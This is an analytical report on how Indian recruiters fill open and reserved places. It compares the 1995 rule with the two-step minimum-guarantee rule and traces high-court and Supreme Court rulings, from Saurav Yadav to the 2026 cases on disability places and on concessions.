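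The 1995 rule's selection meets three of the four conditions. All the places are full. The open count is already 1, its maximum, so no rejected applicant could raise it. The set-aside holder, cm, outscores gw, but giving him her place would lower the open count to 0, so he has no claim to an open place. The selection fails the envy condition because gw, who is unprotected, was chosen over cw, who is protected and has a higher score. The guarantee doesn't justify this choice, since the open count would still be 1 if cw took gw's place.

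The two-step selection passes all four conditions. Both gm2 and cm outscore cw, but replacing her with either man would lower the open count. The other rejected applicant, gw, does not outscore anyone who was selected.

Small changes to the example reveal two more faults. If gw does not apply, there is no general-category woman, so the 1995 rule leaves gm1 and gm2 in the open places. It gives the set-aside place to cm and rejects cw, although she could have filled the women's place. This violates maximal accommodation, but nobody has justified envy, because cw has the lowest score.

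The other fault appears when gw is put back and cm and cw swap ranks. The 1995 rule then gives the set-aside place to cw and the women's open place to gw, whom cw outscores. This breaks compliance with set-asides, and the way the rule fills the women's place leaves cm, a man, without a place. Under the two-step rule, cw takes the open place and cm gets the set-aside one.

### Hiding one's group

The table's third column shows that cw can win admission under the 1995 rule by not declaring her group. She then competes as a general-category applicant and takes the women's open place as the highest-scoring woman. The rule therefore fails incentive compatibility, which Sönmez and Yenmez apply to applicants who hide a trait as well as to those who hide their group.

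But hiding her group is risky. If gw had outscored cw and cm had not applied, cw would have lost the women's open place to gw and would have won the set-aside place only by declaring her group.

Under the two-step rule, an applicant does not risk losing a place by declaring her group or a trait. The authority ignores groups when it fills the open places, so declaring her group cannot hurt her there. If she misses the open places, she can win a set-aside place only if she has declared her group. Declaring a trait can only help her, because it lets her compete for guaranteed places as well as the rest.

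Officials in India have sometimes prevented applicants from hiding their group. A surname often indicates caste, and a diploma may too. In one Bombay case, two applicants had not declared their group so that they could compete for guaranteed open places. The authority asked for their school-leaving certificates, learned their group and refused them those places. The court dismissed their petition. Maharashtra's government had instructed recruiters in 2017 not to recommend a woman from any reserved category for an open place, even if she had applied as an open candidate.

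These practices went beyond the 1995 rule, which let applicants give up their claim to a set-aside place. Sönmez and Yenmez found the same complaint behind dozens of lawsuits. They also describe an applicant who declared her group when three places were set aside for it. The authority later withdrew those places, so she had lost access to the guaranteed open places and got nothing in return. Preventing applicants from hiding their group would not solve the problem, because cw would still lose to gw.

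### Why only the two-step rule meets all four conditions

Theorem 1 in the article shows that, when nobody has more than one trait, the two-step rule is the only choice rule that meets the four conditions. Sönmez and Yenmez derive the theorem from a more general one, but the case of a single guarantee for women has a shorter proof.

Consider the open places first. Anyone without an open place is either rejected or holds a set-aside place. The first three conditions protect the rejected applicants, and the three clauses of compliance give the same protection to the set-aside holders. Together they establish three facts:

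- The open places are full, unless every applicant has one. Non-wastefulness requires this if someone is rejected, and compliance requires it if someone holds a set-aside place.
- Nobody without an open place could raise the open count. This follows from maximal accommodation for rejected applicants and from compliance for set-aside holders.
- Nobody without an open place outscores someone with one, unless a guarantee needs the person with the lower score. This follows from the absence of justified envy and, again, from compliance.

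Suppose the guarantee is for k women. If more than k women hold open places, replacing any one of them still leaves at least k, so the open places must go to the highest scorers. If k or fewer women hold open places, swapping one woman for another leaves the count unchanged, so each of them must outscore every woman without an open place. Replacing a man never lowers the count, so each man with an open place must outscore everyone without one. The open places therefore go to the k highest-scoring women, or to all the women if there are fewer than k, and then to the highest scorers among the remaining applicants. The minimum guarantee procedure makes this same selection.

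The set-aside places are easier because, once the open places are settled, each remaining member of group c either gets one of the group's places or is rejected. By the same argument, the first three conditions then determine who gets a place.

No condition is redundant. If an authority could ignore one of them, it could make a different selection from the five applicants:

| Condition ignored | Selection that becomes possible | Who loses, compared with the two-step rule |
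|---|---|---|
| Non-wastefulness | gm1 and cw in open places, set-aside place empty | cm |
| Maximal accommodation | gm1 and gm2 in open places, cm in the set-aside place | cw |
| No justified envy | gm1 and gw in open places, cm in the set-aside place | cw |
| Compliance with set-asides, if cm and cw swap ranks | gm1 and gw in open places, cw in the set-aside place | cm |

Each selection meets the three remaining conditions. Because the conditions apply to each set of applicants separately, a rule could make one of these selections for this set and follow the two-step rule for every other set.

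The minimum guarantee procedure also does well on merit within each kind of place. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*, prove this for a broader case in which one guarantee may be nested inside another. They show that the procedure's selection has a property they call merit domination over any other selection that fills as many places and meets the guarantees. When both selections are ranked by score, each person the procedure selects scores at least as high as the person at the same rank in the other. The result does not extend to all the places taken together, as an example below shows.

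### Who gains when the rule changes

Switching from the 1995 rule to the two-step rule can't help anyone in the general category. Proposition 1 in the 2022 article shows that any general-category applicant selected under the two-step rule would also have got a place under the 1995 rule. General-category applicants can win only open places, and they compete with more people for those places under the two-step rule. In the example, the number of general-category applicants selected falls from two to one.

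The total number of protected applicants selected stays the same or rises, assuming each protected group has at least as many applicants as there are open places and places set aside for it combined. The set-aside places are then full under both rules, so any open place that the general category loses goes to a member of a protected group.

But an individual group can lose places under the two-step rule. Suppose there is one open place, which must go to a woman if one applies, and one set-aside place each for groups c and d. The applicants, in order of score, are a man from d, a woman from c, another man from d and a man from c. There is no general-category woman, so the 1995 rule gives the open place to the first man. The set-aside places go to the woman from c and the second man from d. Under the two-step rule, the woman takes the open place, and the set-aside places go to the first man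 from d and the man from c. Group d therefore gets one place instead of two, and the other goes to group c.

If the man from c does not apply, the assumption fails and so does the result. The 1995 rule admits all three applicants. The two-step rule leaves group c's place empty and rejects the second man from d, so it selects two protected applicants instead of three.

Sönmez and Yenmez (2019), in *Affirmative action in India via vertical and horizontal reservations*, also examined how adding a minimum guarantee affects the protected classes. Under the 1995 rule, the number of places they win can fall but never rise. The working paper describes this as a tension between the protected classes and the beneficiaries of the guarantee that "disappears under our proposed choice rule". That claim is too strong if it means that the number can no longer fall. For example, if two men from group c outscore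 a general-category woman, and there is one open place and one set-aside place, both men get in without a guarantee. If the open place must go to a woman, only one of them does, under either rule. But under the two-step rule, a guarantee can also raise the group's number, when the woman who fills it belongs to the group.

### How much depends on the wording

How persuasive a uniqueness theorem is depends on its conditions. Aygün and Turhan's objection to the three principles for set-asides alone does not affect Theorem 1, because its conditions are stated in symbols. But they also point out that Sönmez and Yenmez proposed some of the four conditions themselves, whereas Aygün and Turhan's theorem uses only policy goals from *Indra Sawhney*.

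One of the paper's small examples shows that no rule could meet all four conditions if non-wastefulness required the authority to fill as many places as possible. There is one open place and one set-aside place, and the applicants are a member of the group and a general-category applicant with a lower score. Both could get in if the member took the set-aside place. Compliance forbids this, because she outscores the other applicant and no guarantee is involved. She takes the open place, the set-aside place stays empty, and the other applicant is rejected. Non-wastefulness allows this because it only prohibits leaving a place empty when a rejected applicant is eligible for it.

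Which women count towards the open women's places matters even more. Suppose a woman from a protected group counted only if her score put her among the top q(o) applicants. Replacing gw with cw would then lower the open count from 1 to 0, so cw's envy would not be justified. The proof of the theorem still works with this narrower count, but the only rule that meets the conditions is the 1995 rule. That rule takes the highest-scoring women who count and fills the other open places with the highest scorers, who are all among the top q(o). The four conditions therefore can't determine whether the 1995 rule was fair until the law specifies which women count.

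In 2019, Sönmez and Yenmez read *Indra Sawhney* as requiring a protected applicant who benefits from a minimum guarantee to take one of her own group's places, even if she outscored a general-category applicant who benefited from the guarantee in the open places. Their 2022 article instead presents all four conditions as capturing the judgment's principles. Justice Reddy's example of a disabled applicant from a Scheduled Caste, whom he placed in the Scheduled Caste quota, fits the 2019 reading better. The Supreme Court first allowed women of every group to take the open places guaranteed to women in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020).

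The 1995 rule is not incentive compatible, regardless of which women count toward the minimum guarantee. It rejects cw if she declares her group and selects her if she hides it. A rule that makes her lose a place by claiming a privilege is hard to defend under any reading of a law meant to help her.

This argument does not support the last clause of compliance, under which a member who could fill a guaranteed open place may not use a set-aside one. Suppose gw does not apply and the ranking is gm1, gm2, cw, cm. The authority could give the open places to gm1 and gm2 and the set-aside place to cw. Nobody is rejected in favor of someone with a lower score, all the places are full, and cm would gain nothing by hiding his group. Only the last clause rules this out, because it requires cw to take an open place. As a result, gm2 is rejected and cm gets the set-aside place.

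The same woman gets in either way, so the clause does not help women as a group here. It gives group c an extra place, which goes to a man who scores lower than the general-category man he replaces. It can also leave a place empty, as in the example with groups c and d when the man from c does not apply. The argument for the clause is that the authority has promised a woman one of the open places, and cw is the woman with the best claim to it. If she takes the set-aside place instead, her group uses it on someone who could have got in without it, which the over-and-above principle is meant to prevent.

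Sönmez and Yenmez find the legal basis for the last clause in a paragraph of *Saurav Yadav* about a woman from a Scheduled Tribe. If she ranks above "the candidate at Serial No. 64", the authority must move her to an open place and give her old place to the next woman from her tribe's waiting list. This comparison makes sense only if candidate 64 holds an open place, but then the clause about lower-scoring holders of open places already requires the move. Better support comes from the same paragraph, where the judges call the Gujarat procedure "correct and appropriate", because that procedure fills the women's open places from all groups before it turns to the set-asides. However, the judges left the choice of procedure to the authorities, so the last clause has a weaker legal basis than the ban on justified envy, which they imposed outright.

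## How Indian courts came to require the absence of justified envy

For most of the 2010s, Indian high courts disagreed about who could take the open places guaranteed to women. Under the 1995 rule, a woman from a protected group could win an open place on score alone, but any woman brought in to meet the guarantee had to come from the general category. Some states followed this rule, while others let women of every group compete for the guaranteed places. Rejected applicants sued both groups of states.

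### The high courts divide

Rajasthan let all women compete when it hired teachers, headmasters and pharmacists. In *Rajeshwari v. State* (2013), its High Court heard 120 petitions against this practice and ordered the state to return to the 1995 rule. Sönmez and Yenmez consider the decision correct under the law of the time, but ironic because it made the state give up the better procedure.

Four months later the same High Court ruled the opposite way in *Megha Shetty v. State of Rajasthan*. The petitioner, a general-category woman, ranked 184th. The state had given guaranteed open places to women from the Other Backward Classes, the lowest-ranked of whom was 125th. The judges dismissed the case and stressed that the petitioner had not outscored any of these women. Under the 1995 rule her rank should not have mattered, because women from protected groups weren't eligible for those places.

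In March 2016, two high courts gave opposite answers within thirteen days. In the Bombay case, Asha Gholap, a Scheduled Caste woman, had applied for one of 23 places for pharmacists. One place was set aside for Scheduled Castes, and three of the ten open places were guaranteed to women. She had the second-highest marks among the women, yet two women with lower marks got open places. The judges ruled for her, reasoning that the open places were open to everyone, whether or not a guarantee applied, and that "there cannot be two interpretations of the words 'open category'".

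The Allahabad case, *Ashish Kumar Pandey v. State of U.P.*, concerned more than 4,000 police places. Only 19 women had scored high enough to win open places. So few women had qualified that they all fitted within the open places guaranteed to women, and the recruitment board put them there, as the two-step rule would have done. This left the set-aside places to other members of the protected groups and pushed men off the bottom of the open list. Twenty-five applicants sued. The judge agreed with them and held that the state and the board had "played fraud on the principles enshrined in the Constitution". The state appealed and lost.

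Every woman in that recruitment got a place, so no woman had justified envy. The dispute was over which kind of place each woman used up, a question of compliance with set-asides. But the judge gave a much broader reason, that "there is no concept of 'merit'" when an authority makes adjustments for a minimum guarantee. Uttar Pradesh later relied on this ruling to turn away women who did have justified envy.

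The table lists rulings that Sönmez and Yenmez describe or that appear in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), the Supreme Court of India judgment that settled the question. Most of the rulings concern women, but the question is the same for any group with a minimum guarantee.

| High court | Every group may compete for guaranteed open places | Only the general category may |
|---|---|---|
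| Rajasthan | *Megha Shetty* (2013), *Neelam Sharma* (2015), *Mukta Purohit* (2018) | *Rajeshwari* (2013) |
| Bombay | *Asha Gholap* (2016), *Charushila* (2019) | *Rajani Khobragade* (2017) |
| Madhya Pradesh | *Uday Sisode* (2017) | *Arpita Sahu* (2012), *Uday Sisode* on review (2019) |
| Allahabad | | *Ashish Kumar Pandey* (2016), *Ajay Kumar* (2019) |
| Uttarakhand | *Sudhir Kumar* (2018), *Ranjita Rana* (2019) | |
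| Gujarat | *Tamannaben Desai* (2020) | |

Three of the six courts contradicted themselves, and so did Maharashtra's authorities. In *Shilpa Kadam* (2019), the state's Public Service Commission told the Bombay High Court that only general-category applicants could have the guaranteed open places. It cited a 2014 circular and the government's 2017 instruction, which shut out even women who had not claimed membership of a protected group. But in *Charushila*, decided the same year, the state's Advocate General argued before the same court that anyone with the merit for a guaranteed open place could claim it.

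In *Tejaswini Galande* (2019), the authorities refused to consider Galande for the open places guaranteed to women, even though her group had no reserved places in that recruitment. The courts' usual reason for this exclusion, the fear of reserving too many places for protected groups, did not extend to her case. A tribunal upheld the refusal, but the Bombay High Court reversed it.

Such disputes are hard to count. Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, searched the legal database Indian Kanoon for the phrase "horizontal reservation" and found 2,067 cases in the Supreme Court and the high courts as of June 2021. The count excludes the lower courts and judgments that use only the term "special reservation", but it includes cases about other matters, such as whether to carry unfilled places forward. One judgment may also cover many lawsuits, as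 *Rajeshwari* did. The count suggests that litigation over minimum guarantees was common in the higher courts, but it can't show how many applicants lost places because of the 1995 rule.

### The Gujarat steps

The most useful high court judgment is *Tamannaben Ashokbhai Desai v. Shital Amrutlal Nishar*, which the Gujarat High Court decided in August 2020. The case concerned 115 places for police inspectors. Sixty were open, and 20 of those were guaranteed to women. The judges struck down a 2018 government resolution and set out a procedure for the state to follow in future, the two-step rule. Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed the same rule in a working paper in March 2019.

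The Gujarat judges adopted an argument from Uttarakhand. Women from the general category can't compete for places guaranteed to Scheduled Caste women, because those places are part of the Scheduled Caste reservation. If Scheduled Caste women couldn't compete for the open places guaranteed to women either, only general-category women could fill those places, which would amount to a hidden reservation for people outside the backward classes. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone's score, so it would hold even in a recruitment where the 1995 rule happened to select the right people.

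### The police recruitment in Uttar Pradesh

In 2013 Uttar Pradesh set out to recruit 41,610 police constables. Of these places, 20,804 were open, and women were guaranteed 3,550 of the open places. The recruitment led to repeated lawsuits, including a long dispute over candidates who had used correction fluid on their answer sheets. By July 2019 about 3,300 places were still vacant, and the Supreme Court ordered the state to fill them by merit and in line with the reservations.

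The state published its results that November. It had given 188 open places to women, all from the general category, and the lowest-scoring of them had 274.8928 marks. Sonam Tomar, who belonged to the Other Backward Classes, had 276.5949 marks but did not get a place. Twenty-one women from those classes who came before the court had scored above the cut-off.

The state answered that women from the Other Backward Classes and the Scheduled Castes had already filled the places guaranteed to them within their own groups, and that the Allahabad rulings bound it. In *Ashish Kumar Pandey*, in 2016, the state had argued that women should compete for the open places on merit, whatever their group. The judge called that argument "malicious and motivated", and the court imposed the rule that the state was defending four years later. The Supreme Court remarked that the state's 2016 argument had been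 "absolutely correct".

### The Supreme Court's answer

Three judges ruled for Tomar on 18 December 2020. Justice Lalit, who wrote the main judgment, sorted the high courts by whether they took the "first view" or the "second view". The first, which this report calls the inclusive view, allows women of every group to compete for open places guaranteed to women. He found it in Rajasthan, Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat. The second, the exclusive view, allows only general-category women to compete for those places, and he found it in Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh.

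Lalit's main objection was that the exclusive view changes principle halfway through. A Scheduled Caste woman can compete for the open places when an authority first fills them, but not when it then replaces some of the men with women, as if her right to an open place "stands exhausted". This makes sense only if the open places belong to the general category, and a long line of Supreme Court decisions had held that they don't. He quoted a 1959 election case, *V.V. Giri v. Dippala Suri Dora*, about a constituency with one general and one reserved seat. A Scheduled Tribe candidate who stood for the reserved seat kept his right to the general one, because the claim to the reserved seat "is an additional claim".

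In paragraph 31, Lalit then explained that a general-category applicant may lose a set-aside place to someone with a lower score, because that is the purpose of a set-aside. "But the converse can never be true", he wrote, meaning that an open place may not go to a general-category applicant ahead of a higher-scoring member of a protected group. He said that any reading of the law that led to such an "incongruity" had to be rejected. Economists call this condition no justified envy, though the judges did not mention envy.

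The word "never" is too strong on its own. A general-category woman may still get an open place ahead of a Scheduled Caste man who outscores her, if she is needed to meet the guarantee for women. Lalit allowed for this by making the principle subject to permissible reservations, both vertical and horizontal. The formal condition has the same exception.

Justice Bhat agreed and added reasons of his own. One was that the exclusive view discriminates against women, because men from protected groups could move to open places on merit, while women from those groups could not, even with better marks than the selected general-category women. This argument compares men who could win open places without the guarantee with women who needed it. The exclusive view discriminated by caste and class, whatever the applicant's sex. Under it, a woman from a protected group could also take an open place if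 she scored high enough to win it without the guarantee. She couldn't benefit from the guarantee in the open places, but the Allahabad ruling shut out men from protected groups in the same way if they were former soldiers or dependants of freedom fighters.

### Candidate 86 and candidate 88

Lalit tested the two views on a hypothetical recruitment with 100 places. Fifty are open, 20 are set aside for Scheduled Castes, 10 for Scheduled Tribes and 20 for Other Backward Classes. Women are guaranteed 30% of the places in each category. The 50 highest scorers include 11 women, four fewer than the 15 required for the open places.

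To make room, the authority removes candidates 46 to 49, the four lowest-ranked men in the open places. Candidate 50 is a woman and keeps her place. Candidates 46 and 47 belong to the general category and are left without a place. Candidates 48 and 49 belong to the Scheduled Castes, so they move to that group's set-aside places, where they displace one man and the woman ranked 86th.

The next four women from the general category rank 52nd, 64th, 87th and 88th. On the exclusive view, they take the four open places, and candidate 86 gets no place although she outscores two of them. Lalit concluded that on the inclusive view, candidate 86 must get an open place instead of candidate 88.

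This removes the justified envy, but the Gujarat steps give a different result. In Lalit's example, seven women hold Scheduled Caste places before the adjustment. Two are candidates 80 and 86, so the other five must rank between 51 and 79. With candidates 52 and 64, at least seven women rank ahead of candidate 80. Under the Gujarat steps, the four open places go to the four highest-ranked women who don't yet have one, whatever their group, so candidates 86, 87 and 88 cannot get one.

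| Candidate | Exclusive view | Lalit's answer | Gujarat steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, general-category woman | open place | open place | open place |
| 64, general-category woman | open place | open place | open place, unless four other women rank from 51 to 63 |
| Five Scheduled Caste women ranked from 51 to 79 | set-aside places | set-aside places | open places for any among the best four, set-aside places for the rest |
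| 80, Scheduled Caste woman | set-aside place | set-aside place | set-aside place |
| 86, Scheduled Caste woman | rejected | open place | set-aside place, if any Scheduled Caste woman has moved to an open place |
| 87, general-category woman | open place | open place | rejected |
| 88, general-category woman | open place | rejected | rejected |

In Lalit's answer, candidate 80 holds a set-aside place while candidate 87, whom she outscores, holds an open one. Candidate 80 has no reason to complain, since she has a place. The next person in a protected group is left out, but would have got in if one of the higher-ranked Scheduled Caste women had moved to an open place. So the answer satisfies the ban on justified envy but not compliance with set-asides.

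Lalit partly corrected this when he later remarked that a Scheduled Tribe woman who outranked candidate 64 would have to move to an open place. The same reasoning applies to the Scheduled Caste women in his example, but he did not revise the answer.

### What the judges required and what they recommended

*Saurav Yadav* required authorities to consider applicants of every group for the guaranteed open places and barred them from filling an open place with a lower scorer unless a reservation justifies it. Lalit endorsed the Gujarat steps and said that they would satisfy all claims, but he did not make them compulsory, writing that laying down a procedure "must necessarily be left to the concerned authorities".

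Sönmez and Yenmez describe the two-step rule as "not explicitly enforced" but "indirectly enforced" when nobody has more than one trait. They argue that the Court made all four of their conditions compulsory and that only the two-step rule meets all four. The conclusion holds if the Court did make all four compulsory, but the evidence for that is weakest for compliance with set-asides. The Court stated part of that condition in mandatory words in its remark about the Scheduled Tribe woman, but an authority that copied Lalit's answer for candidate 86 could say that it had followed the Supreme Court's example. The safest course for a recruiter is to adopt the Gujarat steps, since the Court has approved them.

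Lalit wrote that the logical consequence of this principle would have been to annul the selection and redo it. But the women already hired had been trained and were working, and there were enough vacancies for the others. He therefore ordered the state to offer a job to every woman from the Other Backward Classes with more than 274.8928 marks. The general-category women kept their jobs. The new appointees' seniority and pay would count only from the date they were appointed.

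The Court rejected the claims of the Scheduled Caste women because none of those without a place had scored above the cut-off. Among them was Reeta Rani, who had brought the application together with Tomar and had 233.1908 marks. The Court also dismissed a separate petition by 14 women who had scored below the cut-off and wanted the state to hire them into unfilled places, because the vacancies did not give them a right to be hired.

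The state can hire the wronged applicants in addition to those already hired only when it has spare places. Doing so also leaves it with a group of constables that no choice rule would have selected for the original number of places. A fair rule would have hired Tomar in place of one of the applicants who was hired.

### Had everyone misread the 1995 judgment?

The Supreme Court and the economists agree that the 1995 rule was bad but disagree about where it came from. Sönmez and Yenmez say that *Anil Kumar Gupta* made it compulsory and that *Saurav Yadav* abolished it 25 years later. On their reading, some of the judges who removed justified envy before 2020 got the law wrong, and the supplement calls the rulings in *Asha Gholap* and *Megha Shetty* erroneous. According to Lalit, the Court had never laid down such a rule, and the high courts that believed it had were relying on sentences "picked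 out of context".

One of those sentences comes from *Rajesh Kumar Daria* (2007), where the Court wrote that the principle for vertical reservations "will not apply" to horizontal ones. The Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh courts took this to mean that protected applicants could not win a guaranteed open place on merit. Lalit's reply, which is convincing, draws on the facts of the case. The recruiters in *Daria* had to guarantee women 11 of 59 open places, and they added 11 women although 11 had already qualified on score. The Court was therefore refusing to apply the rule that people selected on merit don't count toward a reservation, and that rule doesn't determine which women can compete.

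On the text of the 1995 judgment itself, Sönmez and Yenmez have a better case than Lalit. He read its phrase about "respective social reservation categories" as covering only adjustments within a set-aside. But in the preceding paragraph, the 1995 judges had listed those categories as "ST, SC, OBC and OC", where OC stands for open competition. They evidently thought of open competition as a category with its own members, which would not have included a Scheduled Caste woman. *Indra Sawhney* similarly describes a disabled person who "belongs to" the open competition category.

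Lalit's account of what the 1995 judges had to decide is more convincing. The dispute concerned admission to medical colleges in Uttar Pradesh, where 112 of 746 places were guaranteed to special groups such as dependants of freedom fighters. The authorities had taken 110 of the 112 out of the open places, and the question was whether they should have spread them more evenly. Nobody had asked whether a Scheduled Caste applicant could win one of the guaranteed places that stayed in the open part, and the judges described a procedure that excluded such applicants without considering whether it should.

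Calling the inclusive view a legal error is also harsh on the judges who took it before 2020. In May 2016 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to *Neelam Sharma*, the Rajasthan ruling that followed *Megha Shetty*, saying it found "no infirmity" in the ruling. In April 2019 it let the Uttarakhand ruling in *Sudhir Kumar* stand. Both orders were brief and did not discuss the conflict with the other high courts, but a judge in Rajasthan or Uttarakhand could reasonably have taken them as permission to continue.

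### The same question about a disability place

*Saurav Yadav* changed the law in the states that had taken the exclusive view. The Madhya Pradesh High Court (2022) treated the question as settled, citing *Sadhana Singh Dangi v. Pinki Asati*, a December 2021 Supreme Court judgment that quotes *Saurav Yadav*.

The exclusive view returned in a Calcutta dispute over a single place. In 2023 a state-owned electricity company in West Bengal advertised 30 places for junior engineers, including one open place for a person with low vision or blindness. Dipendu Biswas, a general-category applicant with low vision, scored 55.667. Another applicant with low vision scored 66.667 and belonged to Other Backward Classes-A, the more disadvantaged part of those classes in West Bengal. He had missed the five places set aside for his group because others in the group scored higher and none of the five was guaranteed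 to a person with low vision. The company offered him that open place.

Biswas pointed to a note in the advertisement. The note said that if no qualified "UR (PWD-LV)" candidate (unreserved, person with a disability, low vision) was available, disabled candidates "of other categories" would fill the vacancy on merit. Biswas took this to mean that the company could consider other groups only if there was no general-category applicant with low vision. A single judge of the Calcutta High Court rejected this reading in December 2023, but two judges of the same court accepted it on appeal in May 2024, more than three years after *Saurav Yadav*.

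In *West Bengal State Electricity Transmission Co. Ltd. v. Dipendu Biswas* (7 April 2026), the Supreme Court of India restored the single judge's decision. The appeal judges had assumed that "unreserved" was another social category, which the Supreme Court called a fallacy. Unreserved places are those left over after the set-asides. If one of them carries a guarantee for people with low vision, everyone with low vision may compete for it, and the highest scorer gets it. The formal test leads to the same result. Replacing Biswas with the other applicant would still fill the guaranteed place with a person with low vision, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer Biswas.

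The Court had more trouble with the note. It held that the advertisement was "merely stating the obvious", that if no general-category applicant with low vision is available, one from another group may have the place. This reading makes the note redundant, because such an applicant could have the place without it. Biswas's reading gave the note an effect and was the more natural reading of the English. The Court's real reason for rejecting it was that it would have made the selection "patently arbitrary" and contrary to the constitution's guarantees of equality.

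That ground applies to more than the note. In *Charushila*, the Bombay High Court had accepted that a rule or an advertisement could expressly bar protected applicants from guaranteed open places, and *Saurav Yadav* had not addressed this. If preferring the lower scorer violates the constitution, a recruiter can't make it lawful by announcing it in advance. The Supreme Court did not discuss *Charushila*, but the exception seems unlikely to survive.

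*Dipendu Biswas* also extends the principle from women to disabled people, the one group with an explicit federal guarantee. The Court relied partly on Justice Bhat's separate opinion in *Saurav Yadav*. According to Bhat, an authority filling a guarantee must first check whether an applicant can get an open place on merit, and only then consider her group's set-aside places.

Although the company had applied the right rule from the start, filling one place took about two and a half years of litigation. Part of the trouble is vocabulary. The Supreme Court insisted that no social category called "unreserved" exists, but called Biswas an "unreserved candidate" throughout the same judgment. Recruiters who copy that phrase into their advertisements will keep inviting the misreading the Court corrected.

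In both cases the winning applicants had met the same entry conditions as everyone else. The judges in *Saurav Yadav* noted that Tomar and the others had used no special benefit that might disqualify them from an open place. The Court in *Dipendu Biswas* expressly required this, and found nothing to suggest that the higher scorer had relied on a relaxed requirement.

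## Whether using a concession bars an applicant from open places

Indian recruiters often offer protected groups easier entry terms as well as reserved places. Such a *concession* may be a lower application fee, a higher age limit or a lower pass mark in a preliminary test. An applicant who uses one may still outscore people from the general category who win open places. If she can compete only for her group's reserved places, she may get no place, because the cut-off for those is sometimes higher than the open one. The judges in *Saurav Yadav* did not settle whether she may take an open place, because they assumed that the women in the case had used no special benefit.

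### The argument over equal terms

In *Jitendra Kumar Singh* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled for applicants who had won open places after using concessions. Uttar Pradesh was recruiting police sub-inspectors and platoon commanders. It waived the fee for protected groups and raised their age limit by five years, but everyone took the same tests and interview. General-category applicants objected to the concession users getting open places. The judges replied, in a passage that Justice Bagchi (2025) quotes in *Union of India v. Sajib Roy*, that when an applicant uses a concession on age or fees, "the open competition has not commenced".

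On one view, an applicant who uses a concession should still be able to win an open place, because the concession only lets her compete. It adds no marks, so if she outscores the general-category winners, she has done so on the same exam. The over-and-above principle supports the same conclusion. If she has to take a set-aside place when she could have won an open one, another member of her group loses a place because of a concession meant to help the group.

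A case about the Indian Forest Service shows the other side better. In *Union of India v. G. Kiran*, Justice Maheshwari (2026) recounts that the 2013 preliminary test had a pass mark of 267 for the general category and 233 for Scheduled Castes. G. Kiran, from a Scheduled Caste, scored 247.18, and Antony Mariyappa, from the general category, scored 270.68. Preliminary marks did not count towards the final ranking, in which Kiran came 19th and Mariyappa 37th. Both got into the service, but Karnataka had only one open vacancy for someone from that state. The government gave it to Mariyappa and sent Kiran to Tamil Nadu, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Maheshwari reasoned that Kiran would have failed the preliminary test under the general standard.

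This reasoning is stronger when other applicants are considered besides the two men. A general-category applicant who scored 250 in the preliminary test beat Kiran in that test but never sat the main examination, where he or she might have outranked him. The final list ranks only applicants who passed the preliminary test, and some of them needed a higher mark to pass. Age limits also keep out general-category applicants who are a year too old.

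Extra attempts come closer to affecting the result. Suppose an applicant has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the open cut-off each time she sits an examination, independently of the other times. She has a 47% chance of reaching it at least once in six attempts, and a 61% chance in nine. A fee waiver has no comparable effect, because it doesn't exclude anyone in the general category or give the recipient another try.

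All these concessions affect entry, but bonus marks for a protected group would affect the score itself, and the argument from *Jitendra Kumar Singh* does not cover them. The merit score excludes such a bonus, so if an applicant wins an open place only because of the bonus, somebody with a higher merit score has justified envy.

*Vikas Sankhala* (2017) was an intermediate case. Rajasthan had lowered the pass mark in a teachers' eligibility test for protected groups, and a fifth of each applicant's test mark counted toward the final score. The judges allowed applicants who had used the lower pass mark to compete for open places because the same formula applied to everyone. An applicant who passed with 53 marks under the concession received 10.6 points toward the final score, while one with 70 marks received 14. The judges also accepted concessions on fees and age, but not on the number of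 attempts.

### When the recruitment rules decide

The Supreme Court has mostly relied on the recruitment rules instead of choosing between the two arguments. In *Deepa E.V.* (2017), an applicant from the Other Backward Classes needed a higher age limit to apply for a laboratory post with a central government body. Her marks were above the minimum for the general category, but the judges refused to consider her for an open place. They relied on a 1998 central government memorandum, which requires applicants selected under a relaxed standard, for example on age, experience or the number of attempts, to be counted against reserved places and makes them "unavailable for consideration against unreserved vacancies".

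*Sajib Roy* applied the same memorandum to the recruitment of constables for the central armed forces. The upper age limit was 23, with three extra years for the Other Backward Classes, which the applicants had used. They scored below the last person selected from their own group but above the last person selected for an open place, so the bar kept them from being selected at all. A high court ordered the government to consider them for open places, and the Supreme Court reversed that order in September 2025. Bagchi explained that *Jitendra Kumar Singh* had rested on an instruction in Uttar Pradesh that expressly allowed applicants who had used a concession to take open places. He held that applicants who have used a concession on fees or age may win open places by score unless the rules bar them from doing so.

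*Chaya v. The State of Maharashtra* came before the Court in March 2026. Maharashtra required general-category teachers to score 60% in an eligibility test but let protected applicants pass with 55%. It then ranked everyone by a separate aptitude test. Several protected applicants who had needed the lower pass mark outscored the last general-category applicant selected, but the state left them off the merit list. Justice Aradhe (2026) ordered the state to include them because the lower pass mark affected only their eligibility, no rule expressly barred them from open places, and the central government's memoranda did not govern state recruitment.

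The question also arises for minimum guarantees. In *Gaurav Verma v. Airport Authority of India*, Justice Narula (2026) of the Delhi High Court ruled on three former soldiers of about 38 who had applied for posts with an age limit of 30. They scored 59, 60 and 65. The cut-off for the next stage was 59 for open places and 66 for former soldiers. Narula held that people who meet the ordinary age limit and people who enter through a concession compete on different terms. These applicants could therefore compete only for the places promised to former soldiers, so the guaranteed minimum number of places was also the maximum available to them.

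| Case | Concession used | Rules on open places | Open place allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jitendra Kumar Singh* (2010) | fee and age | expressly allowed | yes |
| *Vikas Sankhala* (2017) | lower pass mark | no bar on this concession | yes |
| *Deepa E.V.* (2017) | age | barred | no |
| *Sajib Roy* (2025) | age | barred | no |
| *G. Kiran* (2026) | lower preliminary mark | barred, as the Court read them | no |
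| *Gaurav Verma* (2026) | age | barred by a government letter | no |
| *Chaya* (2026) | lower pass mark | silent | yes |

The results fit Bagchi's rule, but some of the reasoning is weak. In *G. Kiran*, the examination rules provided that protected applicants selected without any concession "at any stage" would not use up reserved places. Maheshwari called it a natural corollary that those who did use a concession could not take open places. That does not follow, because the rule covers only applicants who used no concession. The cadre policy he also relied on has the same gap, since it makes protected applicants selected on general standards eligible for open vacancies without excluding anyone else. The 1998 memorandum contains both the eligibility rule and the bar, which gives *Sajib Roy* a firmer basis.

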